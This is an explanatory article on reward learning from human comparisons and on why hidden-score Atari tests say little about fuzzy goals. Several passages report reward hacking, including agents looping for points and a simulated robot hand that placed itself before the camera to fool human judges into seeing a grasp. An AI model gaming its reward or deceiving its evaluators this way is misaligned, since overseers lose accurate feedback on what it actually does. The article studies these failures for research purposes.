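# Why reward-learning research moved from Atari to tasks without programmatic rewards

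## What reward learning is and how it is tested

Reward learning trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody has written as code. People supply evidence about the goal, most often by choosing the better of two pieces of behaviour. Software infers an objective from their choices, and the system trains on that objective. Developers now use the technique widely on chatbots, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its best-known early experiments with deep neural networks used Atari video games, whose scores are already goals written in code. The researchers hid the score from the agent during training and then used it to grade the result. Later work moved to tasks that have no score, because of differences in what each kind of test can show.

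### Rewards and where they come from

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It receives an observation from its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number, the reward. This repeats, sometimes for millions of steps. Training changes the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. Nobody shows the agent the right action, and the reward for a good one may arrive only many steps later.

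The reward function is the rule behind those numbers: it gives the agent a number at each step, and the agent trains to maximise the total. With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. (At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.) Abel and Herrmann (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a University of Edinburgh lecture, quote the assumption underneath, which the field calls the reward hypothesis: any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. That still leaves somebody to supply the number.

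In a game or a simulator, the reward is usually programmatic, meaning that code computes it from the state of the environment. Such a reward is harder to write for tasks elsewhere. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is unclear which function of the robot's sensor readings should be the reward. A programmer could instead reward a proxy, such as how few objects the camera detects on the table, but the robot could then earn full reward by sweeping the dishes onto the floor. Researchers use the term reward hacking for behaviour that earns high reward without doing what the designer wanted.

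Yu, Wu and Ke (2025), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, trace the difficulty to the reward function having to both define the best outcome and guide the agent towards it. A reward of 1 for a clean table and 0 for anything else defines the outcome well enough, but an agent that has never cleaned a table never receives the 1 and has nothing to learn from. Points for picking up the sponge would help guide the agent, but it could keep earning them by picking up the sponge repeatedly without cleaning the table.

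### The Arcade Learning Environment

Video games avoid much of this trouble because their designers have already decided what earns points. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977 with over 500 games, into a standard testbed for learning agents. Its software runs the games in an emulator. At each step the agent receives the screen as a 160-by-210-pixel image and sends back one of 18 joystick actions (nine stick positions, with or without the button). The software also tracks the score and whether the game has ended. The reward is typically the change in score from one frame to the next, and an episode runs from a reset to the end of the game.

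Pong, a table-tennis game with two paddles, has a very simple reward. The agent moves the right paddle against a computer opponent on the left. The Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Pong*, describes the whole reward in two sentences. The agent gains points when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle and loses points when the ball gets past its own.

Bellemare and colleagues wanted a large, varied set of interesting games designed by someone else, so that researchers could not design the test to suit their own methods. The emulator's speed also helped. It can run at up to 6,000 frames a second, compared with the console's 60, so an agent can play up to a hundred hours of a game in one hour. The software is still used and maintained. PyPI's *ale-py*, its installation page, lists automatic score extraction for more than 100 games, and Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026) record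 a new version on 29 May 2026.

A game's programmed score is only someone's attempt to define the goal of the game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reviews how researchers had used the testbed and describes the score as the most common measure of performance. It warns that in some games an agent can maximise the score by repeatedly collecting small rewards in a loop while ignoring what a human player would consider the main goal. Bellemare and colleagues had earlier found that in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, a policy of doing nothing scored higher than their learning agents because it lost no points.

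### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reward learning replaces the score with a reward model, a neural network that learns from human feedback to predict how good a piece of behaviour is. For Atari the network takes in the last four screens, at a reduced size, and puts out one number. The agent trains on that number exactly as it would have trained on points. Christiano and colleagues set out the loop that much later work follows:

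1. The agent plays with its current policy, and the software records the play.
2. The software picks two clips from the recording, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a judge. The judge chooses the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell".
3. The software adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the judge's choices so far.
4. The agent goes on training by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the model's predictions as its reward. Its new play supplies new clips, and the loop goes round again.

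The steps run in parallel, so the agent does not wait for the judge. The first clips come from an agent whose network still has random settings, so the judge begins by comparing clips of aimless behavior.

Researchers use a reward model mostly because it would take too much time for a person to give every reward directly. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents for 50 million steps. Their 25-step clips lasted about 1.7 seconds, so the full training comes to more than 900 hours of play. Their largest set of comparisons, 6,800, covers at most 0.7% of those steps, and the reward model supplies the rewards for the rest.

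Researchers ask people to compare two clips rather than give each a mark out of ten because Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips much more consistently than they score them. People can also compare attempts at a task they could not do themselves. Demonstrations, the other common kind of human feedback, need someone who can perform the task, and few people can control the joints of a robot that is not shaped like a person.

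### The Bradley-Terry formula

The software discards "can't tell" answers and stores each of the judge's other answers as a preference label, a pair of numbers $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$. The label is $(1, 0)$ if the judge prefers the first clip, $(0, 1)$ if the judge prefers the second, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie. Because the labels record choices and the network outputs rewards, fitting the network to the labels requires an assumption about how rewards lead to choices.

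The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it from the idea that every item has a hidden strength $p$ above zero, and that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i / (p_i + p_j)$. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as $e^R$ allows the score $R$ to be any number, positive or negative. For two clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the rewards that the model predicts, summed over the steps of each clip. Then

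$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

is the probability that the judge prefers the first clip.

If the sums are 3 for the first clip and 2 for the second, then $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^2$ is about 7.4, so the predicted probability that the judge chooses the first clip is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 0.73. Only the difference between the sums matters, so sums of 103 and 102 would give the same probability. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other. Comparisons also cannot determine the zero point of the reward. Ibarz and colleagues therefore shift and rescale the model's output at regular intervals, to an average of zero and a fixed spread, before the agent trains on it.

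Fitting the model means changing the network's settings to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which adds up over all the labels in the database $D$:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu) \in D} \Big[ \mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \Big]$$

In the example, the label adds $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, to the loss if the judge chooses the first clip, and $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31, if the judge chooses the second. A tie adds 0.81, which the network could reduce to 0.69 by giving the two clips equal sums. Each label pushes the two sums apart or together, and the size of the push equals the gap between the prediction and the label. That gap is 0.27 if the judge chooses the first clip, as predicted, and 0.73 if the judge chooses the second.

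The agent needs a reward at every step, but each label covers a whole 1.7-second clip and doesn't show which moment made the clip better. The network has to learn this from many comparisons, by finding which screens appear repeatedly in the clips that judges prefer.

The formula also assumes that a judge sometimes picks the worse clip, but almost never when the two sums differ greatly. Real people press the wrong key on easy pairs too, so Christiano and colleagues assume that the judge answers at random 10% of the time. In the example, this lowers the prediction from 0.73 to 0.71. It also keeps any prediction from exceeding 0.95, so one mistake adds at most about 3 to the loss. Without the correction, a mistake on a pair whose sums differ by 10 would add 10.

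Random errors are easier to handle than systematic bias. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this family of methods, uses the same formula and notes that it does not account for systematic bias in the judge, which could lead to poor inferences about what the judge wants. For example, if a judge of Pong always favours the busier paddle, the labels are consistent, and the reward model will learn to reward busy paddles.

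Researchers have used the same formula for very different models and tasks. In language-model training, the reward model is usually itself a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number for a whole answer. *RENEW* (2026) applies the formula to a learned simulator, using human preferences to make the simulator more faithful.

### Fuzzy tasks, and the question about testing

Neither the loop nor the formula requires a score, so the judge only has to tell better from worse. The method can therefore be used on fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks whose success people can judge but cannot readily define in code.

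A couple of lines of code can determine who is ahead in Pong, but many useful tasks are fuzzier. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) sets the challenge of taking a scenic picture of a waterfall in the video game Minecraft. Code could check that the picture has water in it, and probably that the water is falling. Most people can say which of two pictures is more scenic, but it is hard to think of a formula for this that would still work once an agent was trained to maximise it. Similarly, a program can count the words in a summary of an article, but it is harder to check whether the summary kept the details that matter, because those depend on the article.

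Christiano and colleagues define two ways to grade an agent, depending on whether the judge's preferences follow a known reward function. If they do, the judge always prefers the clip with the higher total, so a successful agent should also collect a high total, which the researchers can add up. An experiment that withholds a known reward during training and then uses it for grading is a hidden-score test. If there is no known reward function, a person has to watch the agent and assess how well it fulfils a goal stated in ordinary language. Christiano and colleagues say that their approach would be practically useful in this second situation, and that solving tasks with no available reward function is the "ultimate purpose" of bringing humans in.

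Most of the early evidence comes from hidden-score tests, which are attractive because the grade is objective. Ibarz and colleagues also valued being able to replace the human judge with a synthetic oracle, a program that labels clips according to the true score, because it let them run many more experiments than people could ever label. But when the judges were human, they too worked from a goal that had already been written down. The contractors who labelled Pong for Christiano and colleagues had written guidance that it is good to knock the ball past the opponent's paddle and bad to let it past one's own, which is the game's scoring rule.

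Reward learning is meant to teach goals that nobody can write down, but researchers can test it on a goal that is already written down, such as the score in Pong, because they can then check the result against a known answer. Success on such a test carries over to unwritten goals only if learning them from a judge is similar enough to learning Pong from a judge. Whether this is true of a goal like "scenic" has to be settled by experiment.

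## Atari experiments in which the agent never sees the score

People had trained agents by judging their behaviour before anyone tried it on Atari. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the idea to TAMER, a method in which people scored an agent's actions and software learned a reward model from the scores. TAMER's tasks were simple enough for an agent to learn quickly, but a good Atari policy can take thousands of hours of play. When Christiano and colleagues began their work, nobody had shown that a few hours of human judgement could guide that much training. Their 2017 experiments, a joint project of the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, became the model for later tests that hid the score from the agent.

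### Why the researchers chose Atari

Atari already had results to compare against. Christiano and colleagues chose the same seven games that DeepMind had used in 2013 to show that a deep neural network could learn to play from the screen and the score. They could therefore train an agent without showing it the score, then use the score to measure how much performance it had lost.

Ibarz and colleagues, who extended the work a year later, said they stayed with Atari because the games are hard enough that a deep network helps and were among the most varied environments available. The games also have a true score, which both the grading and the synthetic oracle depend on. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda from DeepMind, argues for games in general because progress is easy to measure, so researchers can find out which changes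 to an algorithm help.

Researchers still run tests of this kind. For *OPRIDE* (2026), 15 people with gaming experience compared stretches of play from five Atari games.

### Seven games and 5,500 comparisons

The seven games were Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the part of the screen that shows the score, so that neither the agent nor the reward model had access to it. For each game they compared training on labels from human contractors, on labels from a synthetic oracle, and on the true score by ordinary reinforcement learning. Training on the true score showed how well the same learning algorithm could do with full information, and the aim was to do nearly as well without the score.

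The contractors first played each game themselves for five minutes. They then answered 5,500 comparisons per game, at three to five seconds each, which took about five hours. The first 500 pairs came from an agent that had not yet learned anything. After that the software asked for labels at a falling rate, roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}$$

where $T$ is the number of frames so far. The rate falls to half after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. The reward model needs many labels early, or the agent starts by learning the wrong thing, but it also needs some later, because a better agent reaches parts of the game that no earlier clip showed.

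To get more useful labels, the software also selected which pairs to show people. It trained three reward models on different samples of the labels, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, and showed people the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most. This had little effect, and on some tasks it made results worse. Ibarz and colleagues later went back to choosing pairs at random.

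The results varied by game. In Beam Rider and Pong, 3,300 labels from the oracle were enough for the agent to match the one trained on the score, or come close. In Seaquest and Q\*bert, the agent eventually reached a similar level but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, it never caught up, though it improved a good deal. It often cleared the first level of Space Invaders, and it reached about 20 points in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

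Agents trained on people's labels mostly did as well as those trained on the oracle's, or slightly worse. In Enduro, a racing game about overtaking other cars, an agent that steers at random hardly ever passes one, so the score gives it almost nothing to learn from. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, so their labels rewarded the steps that lead up to overtaking, and the agent trained on them beat the one trained on the score. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour, the agent trained on people's labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

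In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) call the Enduro result superhuman but write that in games like Q\*bert and Breakout the system "failed to work at all". That seems too harsh for Breakout, given the improvement in the published results. All the comparisons between people and the oracle are shaky, because each game had only one run with human labels, while the other results were averaged over three runs.

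Christiano and colleagues ran the same test on eight easier tasks with simulated robots, such as making a jointed figure run. With 700 human labels, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 labels from the oracle, they did slightly better, perhaps because the reward model assigned reward to behaviour that usually comes just before a reward.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the reward model each clip's total reward instead of a choice between two clips, to test how much information a comparison loses. On the robot tasks, total rewards worked much worse than comparisons because rewards there vary widely in size and are hard to predict exactly. On Atari, where the researchers had clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

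The labels covered a very small part of the agent's play. Christiano and colleagues put the share at about 0.1% in the abstract of the conference version and at less than 1% in a revised version. The higher figure fits the Atari runs better, because 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips come to at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million in a run. The researchers estimated that a run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were so close, they saw little to gain from reducing the number of labels much further.

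### Backflips and driving level

Christiano and colleagues also taught three behaviours for which the software had no reward function, and gave the feedback themselves:

- Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.
- Half-Cheetah, a two-legged simulated runner, learned to move forward on one leg, from 800 comparisons in under an hour.
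- A car in Enduro learned to keep level with other cars when it would have scored by passing them. This took about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play.

People judged these agents by eye, and the researchers published videos so that readers could do the same. The researchers report that the backflips were consistent, and that the Enduro agent kept its car almost exactly level with other cars for "a substantial fraction" of each game but became confused when the background changed. They give no success rates, no results from a rival method and no ratings from people outside the project. The videos show that the agents could do these things, but it is much harder to tell from them how often the agents failed.

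It is also debatable whether these goals needed human feedback. Christiano and colleagues write that it is unclear how anyone would write a reward function by hand for them. But OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's announcement of the same work, includes one for the backflip, which took two hours to write:

$$\text{reward} = \text{backroll} \times (1 + 0.3 \times \text{height} + 0.1 \times \text{effort} + 0.05 \times \text{backslide})$$

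Here backroll is the speed at which the robot rotates backwards, height is the height of its body, effort is the sum of each joint's action times its speed, and backslide is the speed at which the robot moves backwards. The robot trained on this formula learned to flip, though OpenAI calls the result "a lot less elegant" than the one from human feedback. For Enduro, a program that counted cars passing in either direction could probably grade how well the agent stayed level with other cars. These examples show that an hour of comparisons can be quicker than writing code and can give a better-looking result. They are weaker evidence about goals that can't be written down at all.

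The same announcement describes a problem with judging by eye. A simulated robot meant to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. This fooled the people giving feedback, and the researchers had to add thick white lines to the scene to help them judge depth. In a game with a score, a low score would reveal a trick like this.

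Rahtz's *learning from human preferences*, a software project on GitHub, is an independent reproduction in which one person taught an agent to stay level with other cars in Enduro in about two and a half hours. The game had a time limit so that the weather never changed, and the person's labels ended up covering nearly every position the cars could take on the track. Rahtz points out that the reward model might therefore have memorised examples, with little need to generalise. That would be fine for Enduro, but nobody could label nearly every situation in a more open-ended task.

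### Adding demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues set out to fix two weaknesses of learning from comparisons alone. An agent that explores at random may never do anything worth preferring, so the judge sees only pairs of equally poor clips. Each comparison also conveys just a single choice, which limits a person to a few hundred bits of information an hour, whereas a demonstration shows a whole way of playing at once.

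The researchers used nine games. Six came from the earlier experiments. They left out Space Invaders because they had no demonstrations for it. The other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player has to cross a room of ladders and hazards to reach a key before scoring anything. An expert game tester had recorded three to nine episodes of each of the nine games.

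The experiment compared four set-ups:

1. Imitation alone: the agent learns to copy the tester's actions and gets no other feedback.
2. Preferences alone: the agent learns from comparisons, as in the 2017 experiments.
3. Demonstrations and preferences: the agent first learns to copy the tester, then improves by reinforcement learning on a reward model that comparisons have trained. It keeps practising on the demonstrations throughout.
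4. Demonstrations, preferences and automatic labels: the software also pairs early clips of the agent with clips of the tester and labels the tester's clip as better.

Every set-up with comparisons ran with the full 6,800 labels and again with a half, a quarter and a sixth as many. Across nine games, three such set-ups, four label budgets and three runs of each, that comes to 324 runs and more than a million labels. Most of the labels came from a synthetic oracle. Without it, people would have needed about 1,400 hours to do the labelling, at the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume.

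According to the detailed results, combining demonstrations and preferences beat imitation alone in every game except Private Eye, although the abstract reports seven wins. In six of the nine games, it did so even with the fewest labels. Imitation does badly on most Atari games because the agent soon drifts into situations the tester never encountered, where copying gives it no way to recover.

Agents trained on preferences alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. When the agent has not scored, both clips in a comparison have zero points and the oracle rates them equal. The agent therefore gets a nearly flat reward, has no incentive to explore, and produces more clips with zero points. Demonstrations can break this cycle by taking the agent to places where it scores, but more labels cannot. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, improved results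 significantly. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than an agent with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

Demonstrations did not always help. In Enduro they held the agent back because the tester was not very good at the game. In Breakout the automatic labels hurt performance because the best tactic is to knock a tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball behind it, which the tester never did.

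The next table compares the tester's average score with the scores of two agents that had the demonstrations. One agent trained on a reward model learned from 6,800 synthetic labels plus the automatic ones, and the other trained on the game's true score.

| Game | Tester's average | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
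| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Agents trained on the learned reward scored higher than agents trained on the true reward in Pong and Private Eye, and lower in the other seven games. Ibarz and colleagues say the comparison is unfair to their method, because labels covered less than 1% of the agent's steps, while the agent trained on the true reward saw the score at every step.

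They describe the results on Pong and Enduro as superhuman. The human in question is the game tester, whose best scores were 0 in Pong and 803 in Enduro. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so an average of −8 means that the tester usually lost. Beating that is still beyond any agent that only copies the tester, even perfectly, and this was what Ibarz and colleagues wanted to show. But it is a low bar for "superhuman". (The agent's average of 85 in Breakout is also above the tester's best game, 79, though they do not count it.)

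Seaquest was the worst failure. The player commands a submarine, shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface before the air runs out. The agent never learned to surface. It received only a small penalty when the game ended, and it could score more than that by shooting during the time it saved by not surfacing. Bringing divers to the surface is worth far more points than shooting, but comparisons are poor at conveying how much more. A clip worth 10 points gets the same label when compared with a clip worth 11 as with a clip worth 100. The reward model can learn the size of the gap only if the comparisons happen to include clips of intermediate value.

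The hidden score measures the reward model and the learning algorithm together, so a poor score does not by itself show that the reward model caused it. Ibarz and colleagues used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from Christiano and colleagues, and they compared the two using preferences alone, with broadly similar numbers of labels. The new algorithm scored 1,600 in Enduro and 100 in Breakout, while the old one scored 0 and 20. In Beam Rider, however, the old algorithm scored 10,000 and the new one 3,000. The reward models had nearly the same design, so much of the difference probably comes from how well each algorithm learns from a given reward.

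### Learning from twelve ranked games

Both of these methods need a judge who keeps answering questions while the agent trains. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) removed that requirement. Its method, T-REX, learns a reward model from a small set of recorded games ranked from worst to best, and needs no further feedback. The games can all be badly played, since a reward model that explains why one bad game is better than another may also predict what a good game would look like.

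For each of eight Atari games, T-REX learned from 12 full playthroughs by a partly trained agent at different stages of its learning, ranked by their true scores. Twelve playthroughs make only 66 pairs, far too few to train a neural network, so T-REX compares shorter stretches of play. It picks two playthroughs at random, takes a stretch of 50 to 100 observations from each, and labels the stretch from the higher-ranked playthrough as better. For most of the Atari games, this gave 6,000 training pairs. Many of the labels are wrong because the worse playthrough can contain the better stretch, but the errors tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs. The stretch from the higher-ranked playthrough also has to start at least as late as the other one, which encourages the model to give more reward as the game advances.

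The reward model then fits these labels with the same Bradley-Terry formula, and a new agent trains for 50 million frames on the model's predictions. As in the earlier experiments, the researchers hid the on-screen score.

T-REX beat the best of its 12 recordings in seven of the eight games. Its agent averaged 221 in Breakout, where the best recording scored 32, and 587 in Enduro, where the best scored 84. In Hero, the exception, it scored zero. These averages come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do worse. The recordings were also weak, which made them easier to beat. The demonstrations that Ibarz and colleagues used scored 38 times higher on average. T-REX still outscored their agent in Q\*bert and Seaquest, using 66 comparisons where theirs used thousands. But each of the 66 covers two whole games, and without a score to rank them, someone would have to watch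 both.

Brown and colleagues also trained T-REX on recordings of novice human players, again ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best human recording in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It failed in Ms. Pac-Man and scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600. Like Hero, these two games involve navigating a maze while pursuing several goals. When paid workers ranked recordings of the agent's play without seeing the scores, T-REX still beat the best recording in five of the eight original games.

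Brown and colleagues' check on their reward models is the most useful part of this work for judging hidden-score tests. They took playthroughs of widely varying quality, including some far better than any recording, and compared the reward each model predicted with the true score. Predicted reward rose with the true score in five games but matched it poorly in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero. The Pong model gave high reward to long games that neither side clearly won. The Pong agent still lost by an average of 2 points, which counted as a success because the best recording had lost by 6.

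In Q\*bert, the agent averaged 32,346 points, 40 times the best recording, even though its reward model predicted the score badly. When the researchers watched it play, they found that it had learned a repeatable way to earn points by luring an enemy called Coily into jumping off the edge of the pyramid. None of the recordings showed this. The agent had the highest score in the experiment, but that is weak evidence that the reward model had learned what it was meant to learn from the ranking, and only the separate check on the model's predictions revealed the problem.

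### What a hidden score can test

In games like Pong and Beam Rider, agents that learned only from comparisons performed nearly as well as agents that saw the score. This is good evidence that an algorithm can recover a known objective from a few thousand comparisons, at least well enough to act on it. Before 2017, that was in doubt for anything as complex as an Atari game, and testing it on tasks with an objective score was the right way to find out.

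The objective was also well suited to recovery, because the labels followed a clear goal that did not change during training, whether they came from the oracle, from Brown and colleagues' rankings or from contractors with written guidance. When a task is fuzzy, judges may disagree with one another, notice only part of what matters, or change their minds as they see more examples. None of this happens when the labels follow a score, so a hidden-score test cannot show how well the method handles it.

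Leike and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Atari experiments, treated it as an open question whether a system can learn people's intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". Their research agenda lists this as an assumption on which the whole approach depends. They consider it reasonable because neural networks have learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from enough labelled examples.

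It is also unclear how much the labels contributed in Atari. Shah and colleagues point out that in many Atari games an agent that fails to play as intended soon gets stuck or dies, and *BEDD* (2023), a dataset from their later work in Minecraft, repeats the point. If the game itself reveals what the player is supposed to do, an agent could earn a high score without learning much from the judge.

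## Agents that score well on games without being told the goal

Researchers can measure how much a game's design reveals about its goal by training an uninformed baseline, an agent given no information about the goal, and checking its score. Two groups published such results in 2018, one for Atari and one for a simulated robot, though neither was studying human judges.

### Agents rewarded for surprise

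Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on 48 Atari games with a reward that did not depend on the score. A neural network predicted what the agent would see next, and the agent's reward was the size of the network's error. The field calls this kind of reward curiosity. With $x_t$ for the screen at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the agent's action, the reward is

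$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the predicting network and $\phi$ is another network that condenses a screen into 512 numbers. The predicting network trains on the agent's play throughout. Its errors shrink in any part of the game that the agent visits often, so the agent has to reach something unfamiliar to keep earning.

The choice of $\phi$ made a large difference. Agents did badly when the network had to predict raw pixels, probably because small, irrelevant details made up most of the error. They did well when $\phi$ was a network with fixed random weights. They also did well when $\phi$ was a network trained to infer the agent's action from two successive screens, so that it would represent the things the agent controls.

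The agents also received no signal when a game ended, because Burda and colleagues regard that signal as leaking information about the goal. They note that in Breakout, a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough to produce a high score. An agent stays alive by keeping the ball in play, which also earns points because the ball breaks bricks.

Even without that signal, agents with action-trained features outscored a random player in 75% of the games, and agents with random features in 70%. (A caption in the same paper gives 71% and 67% for most of the training period.) Beating a random player is a low bar, but in some games the scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself. The game-by-game results appear as learning curves, without a table, so they are hard to compare with scores from reward-learning experiments.

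Breakout was one of the successes. Each brick that disappears makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict, so the agent earns curiosity reward by hitting bricks and scores points as a by-product. When the agent runs out of lives, the wall returns to the uniform pattern it has seen many times, so dying reduces its curiosity reward even though nothing marks dying as a failure.

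In Pong, the agent's games grew longer while its score levelled off, because it was maximising the number of bounces and had no reason to win. When the researchers put curious agents on both sides, the rallies lasted so long that the emulator malfunctioned, cycling through background colours and no longer responding to the joystick. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, they also sometimes saw long rallies, because the agent avoided losing points but did not try to score. The T-REX reward model for Pong gave high reward to long rallies too. An agent has to return the ball under all of these objectives, so it needs labels for little more than learning to get the ball past the opponent.

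Curiosity failed in other games, and in Atlantis and Ice Hockey the agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that in such cases the score may have little to do with exploring, or the agent may explore inefficiently. They suggest that curiosity succeeds in some games because people design them so that each stage leads the player to something new. An agent that looks for novelty in Super Mario Bros. will therefore tend to move through the levels, and theirs discovered 11 of them.

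In some environments, curiosity can distract an agent from the goal. The researchers built a maze with a reward at the far end, and agents given curiosity as well as that reward typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television that the agent could switch to a random channel. The agent could now produce unpredictable images without going anywhere, and it learned to reach the goal much more slowly.

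### A constant reward on Hopper

The robot result came from research on imitation. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a network called the discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the agent's. It outputs $D$, the estimated probability that an action in a given situation came from the expert. The agent's reward is often $-\log(1 - D)$, which increases as the agent's behaviour becomes more like the expert's.

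Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, tested this formula with a discriminator that had learned nothing. They fixed $D$ at 0.5, so the agent received $-\log 0.5 = \log 2$, or about 0.69, at every step whatever it did. The agent saw no demonstrations, yet on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, it scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. It also outscored behavioural cloning, which trains an agent to copy the expert's recorded actions.

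A constant reward can teach something because an episode of Hopper ends when the robot falls over. If the agent receives $c$ at each step and the discount factor is $\gamma$, an episode of $T$ steps is worth

$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} c = c \, \frac{1 - \gamma^T}{1 - \gamma}$$

One more step adds $c\gamma^T$, which is positive whenever $c$ is. At $c = 0.693$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted return is 6.6 if the robot falls after 10 steps, 43.9 if it lasts 100 steps and 69.3 if it lasts 1,000. The agent therefore learns to stay upright as long as it can.

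Hopper's own reward function also rewards staying upright. In the standard version of the task, the robot earns 1 point for each step it stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort, and an episode stops after 1,000 steps. A robot that stands still for a full episode therefore earns about 1,000 points. Shah, the lead organiser of the BASALT competition, describes the constant-reward agent in his *Alignment Newsletter* as trained to stand still. The agent's score fits that description, although a robot that hopped forward for a while and then fell could reach the same total. An expert that survives the whole episode also earns 1,000 points for staying upright, so about a third of its score reflects no skill at hopping forward.

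A negative constant has the opposite effect. Some versions of GAIL use $\log D$ as the reward, which is never positive. An untrained discriminator gives a reward of −0.69 at every step, so the agent does best by falling over immediately. The researcher's choice between two standard reward formulas can therefore determine whether the agent tries to survive, before it has any evidence about the goal.

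A reward that is always positive causes trouble when the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give a small example in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent can instead return from state 2 to state 1 and collect the reward for the first move again. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the direct route is worth more only if the first move earns less than about 2% of what the final move earns. In the example it earns 63%, so the agent gets more reward by looping. The same problem appeared with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block in as few frames as possible. Even with 600 human demonstrations, an agent trained on the positive reward completely failed to learn the task.

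The proposed fix is to treat the end of an episode as a state that the agent enters and never leaves, and to let the discriminator learn a reward for that state. Most implementations had implicitly set this reward to zero. If the expert's episodes end in that state, the discriminator can learn to reward reaching it.

### Why equal-length comparisons cannot set the value of survival

Reward models trained on comparisons have a related weakness. If a model adds the same amount $b$ to its reward at every step, the total reward for each of two 25-step clips rises by $25b$. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the totals, which stays the same, so every value of $b$ fits the labels equally well, no matter how many labels there are.

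The agent's behaviour can depend heavily on $b$, however. In an episode that ends after $T$ steps, the offset changes the total by

$$b \, \frac{1 - \gamma^T}{1 - \gamma}$$

which depends on how long the agent survives. Take two reward models that agree on every comparison, one with an offset of +0.5 and the other with an offset of −0.5. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first adds 4.8 to a 10-step episode and 50 to a 1,000-step one, and the second subtracts the same amounts. Unless the rest of the reward outweighs this, one agent will prolong its episodes and the other will cut them short, although both models learned from the same labels.

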